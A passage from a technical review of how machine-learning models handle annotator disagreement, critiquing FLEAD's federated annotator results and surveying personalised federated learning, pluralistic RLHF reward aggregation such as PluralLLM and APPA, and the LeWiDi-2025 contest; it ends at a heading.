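Offensive tweets are rare in EmoEvent. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues count 518 among 7,303 English tweets and 706 among 8,409 Spanish ones. A model can easily settle on always giving the common answer, but other results show that this was avoidable. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also trained a separate model on each annotator's labels and reported the best one. Scored against the majority label, it reached 61.3 on English EmoEvent and 70.5 on Spanish. Like the baseline, that model had only one fixed label for each tweet,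 so a single label per tweet was enough to learn something about offence. (Reporting only the best model flatters this result, and the annotator may have called more tweets offensive than the majority did, which would have made the task easier to learn.)

The training settings may partly explain why the majority-label baseline failed. On the Gab Hate Corpus, the researchers used a learning rate of 0.0005 for 200 epochs. *Beyond Majority Voting* used a rate 25 times lower, 0.00002, for three epochs. A high learning rate can destroy what a pre-trained encoder has learned. But the baseline also failed on EmoEvent, where the rate was ten times lower than on the Gab Hate Corpus. The researchers had also tuned the settings for the baseline before applying them to the other methods, which should have favoured the baseline.

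With a larger encoder, the majority-label baseline's macro-F1 rose from 47.6 to 57.8 on the Gab Hate Corpus and from 78.3 to 86.5 on the English SentiMP tweets. FLEAD's score on SentiMP rose only from 86.8 to 87.1, so its lead there shrank from 8.5 points to 0.6. On offence in English EmoEvent, FLEAD still led by 67.8 to 53.3. At least on SentiMP, most of FLEAD's advantage came from the weakness of the small majority-label model rather than from information that majority labels lack.

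### What a working baseline scores on the Gab Hate Corpus

The majority-label model that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained on the same corpus did learn to recognise hate speech, with 49.5% precision and 68.8% recall on hateful posts. These figures and the class counts in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2,599 hateful posts and 24,977 others) are enough to estimate its macro-F1.

1. With a recall of 68.8%, the model finds about 1,788 hateful posts and misses 811.
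2. With a precision of 49.5%, it flags 1,788 / 0.495, or about 3,612 posts, of which 1,824 are not hateful.
3. It therefore correctly leaves 24,977 − 1,824 = 23,153 posts alone.
4. Its F1 is 2 × 1,788 / (2 × 1,788 + 1,824 + 811) = 0.576 for hateful posts and 2 × 23,153 / (2 × 23,153 + 1,824 + 811) = 0.946 for the others.

The average is 0.761, or about 76, compared with 47.4 for the baseline in the FLEAD experiments and 72.1 for FLEAD. The same calculation gives about 78 for Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' multi-task model. In their experiments, keeping individual labels therefore raised the average by about two points, whereas FLEAD scored about 25 points above its baseline.

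FLEAD's accuracy and macro-F1 also imply an F1 of about 50 on hateful posts, with 46% precision and 54% recall. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reported an F1 of 57.3 for their majority-label model.

These comparisons do not prove that majority-label training beats FLEAD. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used a different encoder, trained it for only three epochs and tested on every part of the corpus in turn, while Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues used a single test set of 5,531 posts. But the choice of test posts alone can't explain a difference of nearly 29 points between two majority-label models. The score of 47.4 reflects a failed training run, so it doesn't show how well a model can learn from majority labels.

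### Does it matter whose labels a client holds?

To find out why FLEAD scored well, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method at a time. They kept the same number of clients but dealt the labels out at random, so that a client no longer corresponded to an annotator. The macro-F1 scores on six of the tasks were:

| Task | Majority labels | Random clients | FLEAD |
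|---|---|---|---|
| EmoEvent, offence, English | 48.1 | 65.2 | 68.4 |
| EmoEvent, offence, Spanish | 47.9 | 71.3 | 74.8 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 47.4 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| ConvAbuse | 56.3 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| SentiMP, English | 78.2 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| EmoEvent, type of emotion, Spanish | 44.1 | 55.1 | 55.2 |

Assigning data to clients at random instead of by annotator lowered FLEAD's scores by 0.1 to 3.5 points across the 12 tasks, or about two points on average. FLEAD's average lead over majority-label training was about 12 points, so roughly five sixths of the gain remained under random assignment. But on the two tasks of deciding whether a tweet shows any emotion, FLEAD led by less than three points, and random assignment removed more than half of that lead.

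(In its ablation results, the study gives FLEAD's accuracy on the Gab Hate Corpus as 81.4 and its macro-F1 as 72.8. These are exactly the figures for ConvAbuse, which suggests a copying error. The main results give 89.9 and 72.1. A separate test with a similar encoder gave 89.3 and 71.5, which supports the main results.)

Even the average two-point benefit is uncertain, because each client on EmoEvent may have combined labels from several people. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues count three annotators for each language. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe three different crowd workers per tweet but do not say how many took part. The same three people probably did not label all of the roughly 8,000 tweets in a language. If the dataset lists each tweet's answers as first, second and third, each "annotator" in the experiment could be a mixture of many people. In that case, random dealing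 should have made little difference, but the largest loss, 3.5 points, was on Spanish EmoEvent.

The figure behind that loss also looks wrong. With random clients, the reported accuracy on Spanish offence is 95.5%, or about 75 mistakes in 1,656 tweets. About 139 of the tweets are offensive, so the model must have found at least 64 of them, and its macro-F1 in a single run would be at least 80. The reported macro-F1 is 71.3, and variation between runs seems too small to explain the difference. If the accuracy is correct, using random clients did no harm on this task and may have beaten FLEAD, whose accuracy was 94.8%. Random clients were also more accurate than FLEAD on English offence (85.5% against 84.0%) and slightly more accurate on ConvAbuse.

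If FLEAD benefits from learning about disagreement, its advantage should grow when annotators disagree more. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues found no such relationship across their datasets. They then made a new version of the Spanish SentiMP data for each possible group of three or four of its five annotators. FLEAD's relative advantage tended to be larger where agreement (kappa) was below 0.58, but they saw no solid trend.

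Repeatedly averaging model parameters seems to help even when the averaging isn't tied to annotators. In another ablation, the researchers trained several multi-task models and averaged their parameters at intervals, as FLEAD does. The averaged model beat the ordinary multi-task model on 11 of the 12 tasks and tied on the other, but it never scored as high as FLEAD.

### The missing soft-label baseline

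Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues did not compare FLEAD with the obvious alternative, a single model trained on soft labels, or with an ordinary model trained on all the individual labels without annotator identifiers. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the benefit of federated training from the benefit of using all the labels.

Other research suggests that the labels matter more. In tests by Kurniawan and colleagues, training on soft labels or on individual labels without annotator identifiers usually beat methods that use annotators' identities, including an ensemble with a model for each annotator. Those tests did not include FLEAD.

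Experiments with photographs help explain how a method could do better than soft labels without knowing who gave which label. *Same Target, Different Basins* compared training on soft labels with training on one annotator's label at a time. The two approaches worked equally well with the full set of labels, but with only five labels per image, training on one label at a time reduced the prediction loss from 0.586 to between 0.556 and 0.565. FLEAD also trains on one label at a time, and most of its datasets have about three labels per text, so it could have a similar advantage over soft labels. An ordinary model that sees the individual labels in turn could have the same advantage.

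The same study also moved whole sets of labels from one image to another. Accuracy fell from about 87% to 12%, roughly what guessing among ten categories would achieve. In the FLEAD ablation, the labels moved between clients but stayed with their texts, and performance barely changed. Keeping each label with its text mattered much more for performance than keeping it with its annotator.

### Distance from the annotators' actual split

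To compare each model's probabilities with the annotators' soft labels, the researchers used a measure called DistCE, from Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. If f_c is the model's probability for class c and π_c is the share of annotators who chose it, the distance for one text is

DistCE = ½ Σ_c |f_c − π_c|.

For a tweet with the labels {1,1,0}, a model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.95 has a distance of ½(|0.95 − 0.67| + |0.05 − 0.33|) = 0.28. Distances range from 0, a perfect match, to 1.

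FLEAD's average distance was the smaller one on every task reported. (The Gab Hate Corpus is missing because the individual labels for its test posts were not available.)

| Task | Majority labels | FLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| EmoEvent, offence, English | 0.486 | 0.285 |
| EmoEvent, offence, Spanish | 0.501 | 0.291 |
| SentiMP, English | 0.824 | 0.383 |
| SentiMP, Greek | 1.051 | 0.468 |
| SentiMP, Spanish | 1.127 | 0.466 |
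| ConvAbuse | 1.305 | 0.761 |

Three of the distances for majority labels are above 1, the maximum possible value. For tasks with one label per annotator, 1 minus this distance equals soft accuracy, a score Kurniawan and colleagues use for the share of the annotators' judgements that a model predicts correctly. A distance of 1.305 would therefore mean that the model predicted −30.5% of the judgements correctly.

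The researchers may have left out the factor of ½, which would allow values up to 2 and double every distance without changing which method came first. Or they may have taken a square root, since the "1/2" in their printed formula could be read as an exponent. The limit would then be about 1.41, and the comparison of averages could change, although differences this large would probably remain.

The ordinary values also seem high. Baan and colleagues tested a standard classifier on sentence pairs chosen because annotators had disagreed about them, and found an average distance of only 0.26. A simple correction that makes a model less confident without changing its answers reduced the distance to 0.22. It used no information about which annotators had disagreed. Models trained for hundreds of epochs on majority labels tend to become very confident, so some of FLEAD's advantage may come from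 lower confidence on all texts rather than from identifying the disputed ones.

Three annotators also give only a rough estimate of how a population would divide. With three labels and two classes, the soft label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Baan and colleagues, by comparison, had 100 labels for each sentence pair.

### Mistakes that an annotator would also make

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also counted how often a model's mistakes matched a dissenting annotator's label. On the English offence task, 85.9% of FLEAD's mistakes matched at least one annotator's label, compared with 49.8% of the majority-label model's. FLEAD's share was also higher on the other ten tasks they examined.

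Based on the accuracies above, FLEAD made about 232 mistakes on the 1,447 English test tweets, more than twice as many as the majority-label model, which made about 104. But FLEAD made fewer mistakes that no annotator agreed with, about 33 compared with about 52.

Most of FLEAD's mistakes must have been false alarms. With 232 mistakes, a model could reach a macro-F1 of at most about 68.8 on these tweets, and only by finding every offensive one. FLEAD scored 68.4, so unless its five runs differed greatly, it found nearly all of the 103 offensive tweets and wrongly flagged about 230 others. For most of those 230 tweets, one of the three workers had chosen the offensive label. In this test, one such label was often enough for FLEAD to flag a tweet, even though averaging should draw the probability towards 0.33, below the usual threshold. An operator who wants to miss as little abuse as possible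 might welcome this, but a soft-label model with a lower threshold might do the same, and the researchers did not try one.

In a two-class task, a mistake is defensible whenever the annotators disagreed about the text, because any dissenter must have chosen the model's answer. Two models that are both wrong about a text have also given it the same label, so on the English offence texts that both FLEAD and the baseline got wrong, the share of defensible mistakes was 52.4% for each. The comparison is more informative when there are three or more possible answers. On the English SentiMP tweets that both models got wrong, at least one annotator had agreed with FLEAD in 61.2% of cases and with the baseline in 34.4%.

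(On ConvAbuse, the two models' scores for shared mistakes were different, at 79.3% and 51.6%, which is possible only with more than two labels. Yet always choosing the most common label could score 46.3 on macro-F1 only with two. The study seems to have used different versions of the ConvAbuse labels for different measurements.)

The researchers tested whether new readers would find FLEAD's mistakes reasonable. They showed two outside annotators the SentiMP tweets that both FLEAD and the baseline had misclassified, along with each model's label. The annotators could agree strongly, agree partly or disagree strongly with each label. In all three languages, they agreed more with FLEAD's labels than with the baseline's. For example, the official label for a tweet about "Boris Johnson's diabolical record in 2020" was neutral, while FLEAD labeled it negative and the baseline labeled it positive.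 Both annotators strongly agreed with FLEAD's label, which suggests that the official label was wrong.

This test provides limited evidence. FLEAD's accuracy implies that it misclassified only about 55 to 65 tweets in each language, so there were at most that many to review. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues acknowledge that the outside annotators shared some demographic characteristics with the original ones. People with other backgrounds might have judged the tweets differently.

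### Later comparisons

No independent replication of FLEAD seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest study is *Beyond Majority Voting*, which reports 73.6 on the Gab Hate Corpus for its multi-task model with clustered annotators, 1.5 points above FLEAD. But the study did not run FLEAD. It took its figures for models of individual annotators from the FLEAD experiments, and its majority-label baseline has the same score as FLEAD's, 47.4. Its apparent gain of 26 points over majority voting therefore has the same problem as FLEAD's gain. The 73.6 is also below the roughly 76 that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' majority-label model would score.

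A fair replication would first need a majority-label model that had learned the task, with settings tuned separately for each method. It would also need a soft-label model, a model trained on individual labels without annotator identifiers, and data in which each client is a single person.

It would also have to identify who benefits. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues did not analyse annotators' culture or religion, and they did not separate disagreements over values from those caused by ambiguity or carelessness. The EmoEvent workers in Spain and the United States labelled different tweets in different languages, so a gap between the English and Spanish results could come from the tweets, the language or the encoder as easily as from the annotators' views about offence.

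## Can a federated system keep the views of different groups apart?

A federated system can keep different views apart if the server averages only part of each client's model, or averages only the models of clients who agree. Researchers have proposed several such designs but have mostly tested them on tasks where the clients do not judge the same texts. Federated systems that represent countries and demographic groups usually produce one shared model, as FLEAD does.

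### Designs that stop short of full averaging

FedAvg trains a single model to minimise the average loss across all clients. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023) points out that when clients' data differ, this model may be very far from the best one for any individual client. Personalised federated learning therefore lets each client keep its own version of some parameters or of the whole model.

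Suppose that annotators A, B and C agree about everything except jokes about religion, which only C finds offensive. All three call insults offensive and other jokes harmless. Imagine an encoder that turns each comment into just two numbers: i, which is 1 if the comment contains an insult, and r, which is 1 if it is a joke about religion. The classification layer then computes the score

z = 6i + wr − 3,

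and the probability of "offensive" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The labels of A and B fit w = 0, and C's labels fit w = 6. For a joke about religion, A's layer gives a score of −3 and a probability of 0.05, while C's gives a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95. If the server averages the three layers, w becomes 2, the score is −1 and the probability is 0.27. The averaged model calls the joke harmless, and nobody can tell from it that C disagrees.

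The simplest remedy is to average only the encoder and keep each annotator's classification layer private. For an encoder that outputs 768 numbers, a private yes-or-no layer has only 769 parameters, compared with over a hundred million in the encoder. This is much like the multi-task model, except that each classification layer stays with its annotator. A 2019 method called FedPer works this way, and *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2025) also uses it to make the last few layers of the encoder private.

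A private classification layer can only use distinctions that the shared encoder makes. If the encoder represented jokes about religion and jokes about football the same way, C's layer could not treat them differently. C's training pushes the encoder to separate them, but A and B don't need the distinction, so averaging may weaken it.

An adapter, a small set of extra parameters inside the network, avoids this problem because it can change how the network represents a text. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) give each client a private adapter on top of a shared language model. The model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Judged by the size of the gradient, training came closer to a solution with adapters than without them. Jiang and Sarkar describe the method's accuracy for each client only as competitive.

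In **local fine-tuning**, the server first trains one model with all the clients, and each client then trains a copy of it further on its own labels. In the example, C's further training raises the probability for jokes about religion from 0.27, while A's and B's training lowers it. The system ends with three complete models. Too little further training leaves all three close to the average, and too much on a few labels can erase what the model learned from the other annotators. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that this two-stage approach is common, and questions whether a model that averages conflicting preferences is a good starting point for each client.

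**One model per cluster.** A server can also keep several shared models, each for clients who label alike. Ghosh, Yin and Chung (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, introduced a method called IFCA that finds the clusters during training. *Adaptive Expert Models for Personalization in Federated Learning* (2022) sets out its steps for each round:

1. Each client calculates the loss of every cluster model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest loss.
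2. The client trains that model further and returns it.
3. The server applies FedAvg separately to each group of clients that made the same choice.

In the example, A and B would share one model and C would have another. The method uses no information about annotators' backgrounds, so a cluster might not correspond to a religion or country. Ghosh and colleagues' method beat others by 5% to 8% on image benchmarks that the researchers had divided into clusters themselves.

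A disagreement about one narrow subject is harder to find. Suppose C has labelled 100 comments, of which five are jokes about religion. The model that A and B share has an average loss of 0.10 on the other 95 comments and 3.00 on the five jokes, or 0.245 overall. A model that had learned C's view would have a loss of 0.05 on the jokes. If its loss on the other comments were also 0.10, its overall loss would be 0.098, and C would choose it. But it would have fewer labels to learn from, so its loss on the other comments might be higher. If that loss were 0.30, its overall loss would be 0.288, and C would join A and B. The server would then average away C's objection to jokes about religion because C agrees with the others about everything else.

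*Proximity-based Self-Federated Learning* (2024) describes comparing clients' gradients or model parameters as alternatives to comparing losses. It also notes that existing clustering methods need the number of clusters in advance. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) uses clustering because one client's useful updates can interfere with another's when the server averages them.

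Clusters can also lose their separate views after training. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), each cluster of clients trains a model to choose the better of two chatbot answers, and the models then vote. The clusters must be the same size. If 20% of clients share a view and there are three clusters, those clients can make up at most 60% of one cluster, and the other two clusters can outvote it.

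### Finding the split by comparing predictions

The table shows what each design would store for A, B and C if training succeeded.

| Design | Stored after training | Probability that a joke about religion is offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Full averaging | One model | 0.27 |
| Private layers | One encoder and three classification layers | 0.05 for A and B, 0.95 for C |
| Local fine-tuning | Three complete models | Close to 0.05 for A and B, close to 0.95 for C |
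| Two clusters | Two complete models and a record of who uses which | 0.05 for A and B, 0.95 for C |

To find the split, an organiser could run the same new comments through each annotator's version and average the differences by subject:

d(A, C) = average of |p_A(x) − p_C(x)| over the comments x on that subject.

A and C differ by 0.90 on jokes about religion and by zero on insults and other jokes. A and B do not differ on anything. If someone has sorted the comments by subject, the organiser would learn that C disagrees and what C disagrees about. Linking the disagreement to C's religion or nationality would require information about C and evidence from more than one person.

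Two models can also differ because one had less data or a different random start. A simple check is to hold back some of C's labels on jokes about religion during training. If C's version predicts those labels better than A's does, the difference probably reflects C's judgement.

If the private layers stay on the annotators' devices, the organiser cannot run comments through them to compare the annotators' views. The annotators would have to send back predictions for a common set of comments, which would reveal the opinions that the private layers were supposed to protect. Anonymous predictions would be a compromise, because the organiser could see that one in three annotators would object to a comment, but not which ones.

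### REACT: clients based on the targets of hate speech

Ye and colleagues tested private layers and adapters on hate speech in a study released in 2024 and published in November 2025. Their dataset, REACT, contains about 10,000 sentences in Afrikaans, Korean, Russian and Ukrainian. The sentences concern six groups: Black people, LGBTQ people, women, Russians, Russian-speaking Ukrainians and Ukrainian war victims. The researchers asked people who knew the language and the local context to supply positive, neutral and hateful sentences about a given group, with and without swear words. These contributors took most of the sentences from social media, forums and news sites, and wrote some themselves or edited the output of AI tools.

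The federated experiment had four simulated clients, each with one language and one target group. A second native speaker labelled part of the data, and Ye and colleagues tested the models only on sentences where both speakers agreed.

| Client | Sentences collected | Kappa, hateful or not | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans, Black people | 2,028 | 0.82 | 87 |
| Afrikaans, LGBTQ people | 1,016 | 0.58 | 225 |
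| Russian, LGBTQ people | 772 | 0.93 | 111 |
| Russian, war victims | 1,960 | 0.74 | 154 |

The researchers gave each client only 0, 3, 9 or 15 training sentences to imitate communities with almost no labelled data. Training lasted five rounds, with one pass through the data per round. They used two multilingual encoders, mBERT and the smaller Distil-mBERT, and averaged the scores over five runs.

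They conclude that ordinary federated training, without private layers, consistently helped the clients, but their figures are mixed. With nine training sentences per client, all four clients did better than when they trained alone, by 0.01 to 0.06 in macro-F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). With 15 sentences, mBERT improved for all four clients, while Distil-mBERT got worse for three, by up to 0.11. Even with no training sentences, when the two setups should differ only by chance, their scores differed by up to 0.08, which is more than many of the reported gains.

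Personalisation made little difference on average. The table shows the change in macro-F1 compared with ordinary federated training, averaged over the clients and the four amounts of training data.

| What each client kept private | mBERT | Distil-mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Classification layer | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Classification layer and last encoder layer | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Classification layer and last two encoder layers | −0.04 | −0.01 |
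| Classification layer and last three encoder layers | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Adapters, while the shared part also trained | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Adapters, while the shared part stayed fixed | −0.13 | −0.10 |

In the last row, the clients share nothing, so each learns from at most 15 sentences. The averages also hide large differences between clients. With three private encoder layers and 15 training sentences, mBERT's score fell by 0.14 on Afrikaans sentences about Black people and rose by 0.06 on Russian sentences about LGBTQ people. Distil-mBERT's scores fell for every client with three training sentences and rose for every client with nine. Adapters raised mBERT's scores by up to 0.13 on the Russian LGBTQ data and 0.09 on the data about war victims, but they did not help every client.

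Ye and colleagues suggest that personalisation might help more with a larger and more varied set of clients. They argue that it may still be worth using for privacy, because it keeps the most sensitive layers on the client's device without much loss of accuracy.

These results provide little evidence about whether private layers can preserve disagreement, because REACT's clients do not disagree. Each client represents a group that hate speech targets, and no two clients label the same sentence. A single model could in principle fit all their labels, since recognising hate against war victims in Russian does not conflict with recognising hate against Black people in Afrikaans. Private layers would be more useful where two clients give the same sentence opposite labels. The test sets also leave out every sentence on which the two native speakers disagreed. A client's labels may not be the judgements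 of the group it is named after, since the researchers chose the data collectors for their knowledge of the language and context, not for belonging to the group.

### PluralLLM: one model that takes examples from each group

Research on chatbots comes closer to giving each group with a different opinion its own client. Developers often train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people's preferences conflict, the scores from a single reward model must either favour some of those preferences or reflect a compromise.

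In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a preference predictor on international opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, with each group of respondents as a client. Each group's data gave the share of its members who chose each answer to a question. During training, the predictor received some of a group's questions and answers as examples and predicted the group's answers to other questions. The server combined the clients' models with FedAvg.

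The process produces one shared predictor, which can still give different answers for different groups. To predict how a country would answer a new question, the user supplies examples of that country's previous answers. The predictor's parameters stay the same for every country. In the case of A, B and C, the user could obtain C's view by supplying some of C's labels, though these would have to include something related to jokes about religion. The predictor can also represent a new group without further training. A more recent paper, *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), similarly trains one reward model and adjusts its predictions with a summary of each user's preferences.

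Srewa and colleagues trained on 60% of the groups and tested on the remaining 40%. Compared with training on the pooled data, federated training improved the predictions by about 4%, and the scores were almost equally even across groups under both methods. They also report that federated training converged 46% faster, reaching 95% of its final loss after 634 rounds instead of 1,180 epochs. But it took more computation, because each round included six local epochs. Each group's data therefore went through about 3,800 epochs, more than three times as many as in pooled training.

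### Average, minimum and adaptive weighting

PluralLLM predicts what each group would prefer. When it is used to train a chatbot, each answer receives a separate score, or reward, from each group, and the server then has to combine these into one number.

Suppose three groups score two answers between 0 and 1. Groups A and B like the first answer very much, and group C does not.

| | First answer | Second answer |
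|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Group B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Group C | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average | **0.70** | 0.63 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | **0.60** |
| Adaptive, C poorly served so far | 0.12 | **0.23** |
| Adaptive, all equally served so far | **0.24** | 0.21 |

Averaging favours the first answer, although C dislikes it. The minimum rule counts only the least satisfied group and favours the second, at some cost to A and B. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a formula that includes both rules as special cases:

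(1/α) log[(1/N) Σ_i exp(α r_i)],

where r_i is group i's reward and N is the number of groups. As α approaches zero the result approaches the average, and a very large negative α gives the minimum. The same α applies to every group throughout training.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, give each group a weight that depends on how well the chatbot has served it so far. The system keeps a running record h_g of each group's rewards, in which the latest round counts for 20% and the previous record for 80%. Group g's weight is

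α_g = exp[(1 − h_g)/0.1] / Σ_k exp[(1 − h_k)/0.1],

and the combined reward is log[(1/N) Σ_g exp(α_g r_g)].

If the records are 0.8 for A and B and 0.5 for C, C's weight is 0.91 and the others have 0.045 each. The second answer, which C prefers, then has the higher combined reward. Once C's record catches up, all three weights are equal and the first answer again has the higher combined reward. The rule therefore helps a group while its record is lower than the others', whereas the minimum rule is always based on only the least satisfied group. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average.

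### Results for countries and American groups

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025) compared the average, minimum and maximum rules with an early version of the adaptive rule. The clients were countries in the Pew surveys, and the chatbot was Gemma-2B, a small Google model. It had to estimate what share of people would choose each answer to a survey question, or rank the answers by popularity.

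The evaluation recommends the adaptive rule, but its results give little reason to prefer it. On the ranking task, when the researchers used a measure called the Borda score for both training and testing, the adaptive rule had the highest average across countries (0.61, against 0.58 for averaging). For the worst-served country, averaging scored slightly higher (0.47 against 0.45). The paper's text gives the adaptive rule's score for that country as 0.61, which appears to be the average across countries instead.

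On the other task, the adaptive and average rules performed almost identically with two of the three reward measures. A likely reason is the switch to plain averaging. The researchers measured how evenly the chatbot served the countries with an index that averages

1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

over the questions, so that 1 means identical rewards for every group. The early version switched to averaging at 0.9, but on those measures the index was already at least 0.97 before the feedback training began. The adaptive weights were therefore probably inactive for most of the training. APPA raised the threshold to 0.99.

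The APPA study used three small language models and two sets of surveys: the international Pew questions, with countries as clients, and American surveys, with clients such as Protestants, Republicans, men and people in the South. As a baseline, the researchers trained each model on the most common answer across all groups, which is a form of majority label. They then used that model as the starting point for training with each rule. These are the Borda scores for the worst-served group on the ranking task:

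| Groups | Language model | Majority label | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| American groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

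The headline improvement of up to 28% over averaging comes from the first row (0.461 against 0.359). Part of that gain reversed an earlier drop in the score. Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-served country before any of this training, so APPA ended only 6% above the original model. On the task of estimating how people would divide, APPA beat averaging for the worst-served country by about 4% with Gemma and Llama and 15% with Qwen.

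APPA did little for the worst-served American groups. The minimum rule beat it with two of the three language models. The majority-label baseline scored higher for the worst-served group than any of the three rules with Gemma and Qwen. All these scores are low. A random ranking of four options would score 0.25 on average, although the number of options varies between questions.

Srewa and colleagues also measured success against PluralLLM's predictions of what each group would answer, not directly against the survey results. Any error in those predictions affects both the training and the test.

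### What the shared chatbot cannot show

APPA and the December 2025 evaluation each produce one chatbot that all groups share. Its instructions refer to what "a typical group" would choose and do not name a country, so it gives the same answer whichever group the user has in mind. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) objects more generally that a single shared model serves an aggregate preference and cannot satisfy all clients when their preferences conflict.

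A chatbot can score well even when it has lost a disagreement between groups. Suppose 90% of people in one country answer "yes" to a question and 90% in another answer "no". A chatbot that predicts an even split describes neither country, but it earns the same reward for both, so the evenness index is a perfect 1. The reward that APPA uses for each country is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the chatbot's estimate and PluralLLM's prediction for that country. If PluralLLM predicts both countries correctly and the divergence is in bits, each reward is about 0.85. APPA's actual scores for the worst-served country were between 0.81 and 0.84, which a chatbot could reach even after merging two opposite opinions.

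PluralLLM keeps the disagreement because it still makes a separate prediction for each country. An organisation that wanted to see where countries differ would have to compare those predictions, not the chatbot's answers.

### No federated test with annotators of known culture or religion

No federated study seems to have appeared by December 2026 in which the clients are annotators of known culture or religion who judge the same potentially offensive texts. Existing studies each have some of the necessary parts:

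| Study | Clients | Same items for all clients? | Judgements of offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEAD | Annotators, with no analysis of background | Partly | Yes |
| REACT | Targets of hate speech | No | Yes |
| PluralLLM and APPA | Countries or demographic groups | Largely | No, survey answers |

Each client in APPA holds a summary of many people's answers, and the groups overlap. For example, a conservative Protestant man from the South belongs to four of them. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) trained separate moderation models for servers on Mastodon, a social network run by many independent communities. Those communities moderate different posts. To study inconsistent labels for harmful content, the researchers altered a set of training data.

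Suitable labels already exist outside federated research. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) uses a hate speech dataset that records eight facts about each annotator's background, including country and religion. It models combinations of these characteristics, such as American and Christian, because it is impossible to tell from a label alone which characteristic influenced it. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, which leaves fewer labels to learn from for each one.

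Researchers could also simulate clients with D3CODE, which averages about 8,000 labels from each of 21 countries. They could give each country a private classification layer, then repeat the experiment with randomly chosen groups of annotators, each the same size as a country's group. If the countries' layers differed no more than the random groups' layers, the system would not have found a cultural difference. The same test for religious groups would need a dataset that records religion.

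## How well can models predict what an individual annotator would say?

Giving each annotator a separate model or output preserves that person's view only if the predictions are accurate. The best public test of such predictions is a 2025 contest on four datasets. On three of them, the leading systems clearly beat simple guesses. On the largest, an irony dataset, the best system made only about 9% fewer mistakes than a program that always gives the most frequent label. Annotators' earlier labels have been more useful for prediction than their demographic characteristics, and models have had little success with people for whom they had no earlier labels.

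### Four datasets, none about offence

Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of contests in which teams train systems on the same data and then predict labels for new texts. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third edition, which had four datasets:

| Dataset | What the annotators judged | Texts | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
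| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 31,984 |
| Irony | Whether a reply on Reddit or Twitter is ironic | 18,778 | 506 | 94,342 |
| Paraphrase | How far two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Inference | Whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither | 500 | 4 | 1,933 |

The irony results may not carry over to offensive language. People who disagree about whether a reply is ironic have usually understood it differently, while disagreements about offence often come from different values.

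The organisers report that 15 teams took part, but the leaderboard lists 13 teams and two baselines, so their count may include the baselines. Teams could enter either or both of two tasks, predicting how a text's annotators were divided and predicting each annotator's own label.

### Two scores for the same text

For yes-or-no labels, the contest scored the predicted division by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of each label. It scored individual predictions by error rate, the share of annotators whose label the system got wrong. Suppose that annotators A, B and C give a reply the labels {1,1,0}:

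| Prediction for A, B and C | Predicted share of 1s | Manhattan distance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,1,1} | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| {0,1,1} | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The prediction {0,1,1} gets the split between labels right but makes A the dissenter instead of C, so the distance can be perfect even when the prediction is wrong about who disagrees.

On rating scales, the organisers penalise small errors less than large ones. In one example from the sarcasm data, someone replies "hi" to "hi", and four annotators rate the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2. A system that predicts 2 for all four is wrong by an average of 0.75 points. The organisers divide this by the width of the scale, which is 5, to get a score of 0.15. They score the predicted distribution of ratings with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones.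 Here half would have to move from 2 to 1 and a quarter from 2 to 3, which gives 0.75.

### Who won

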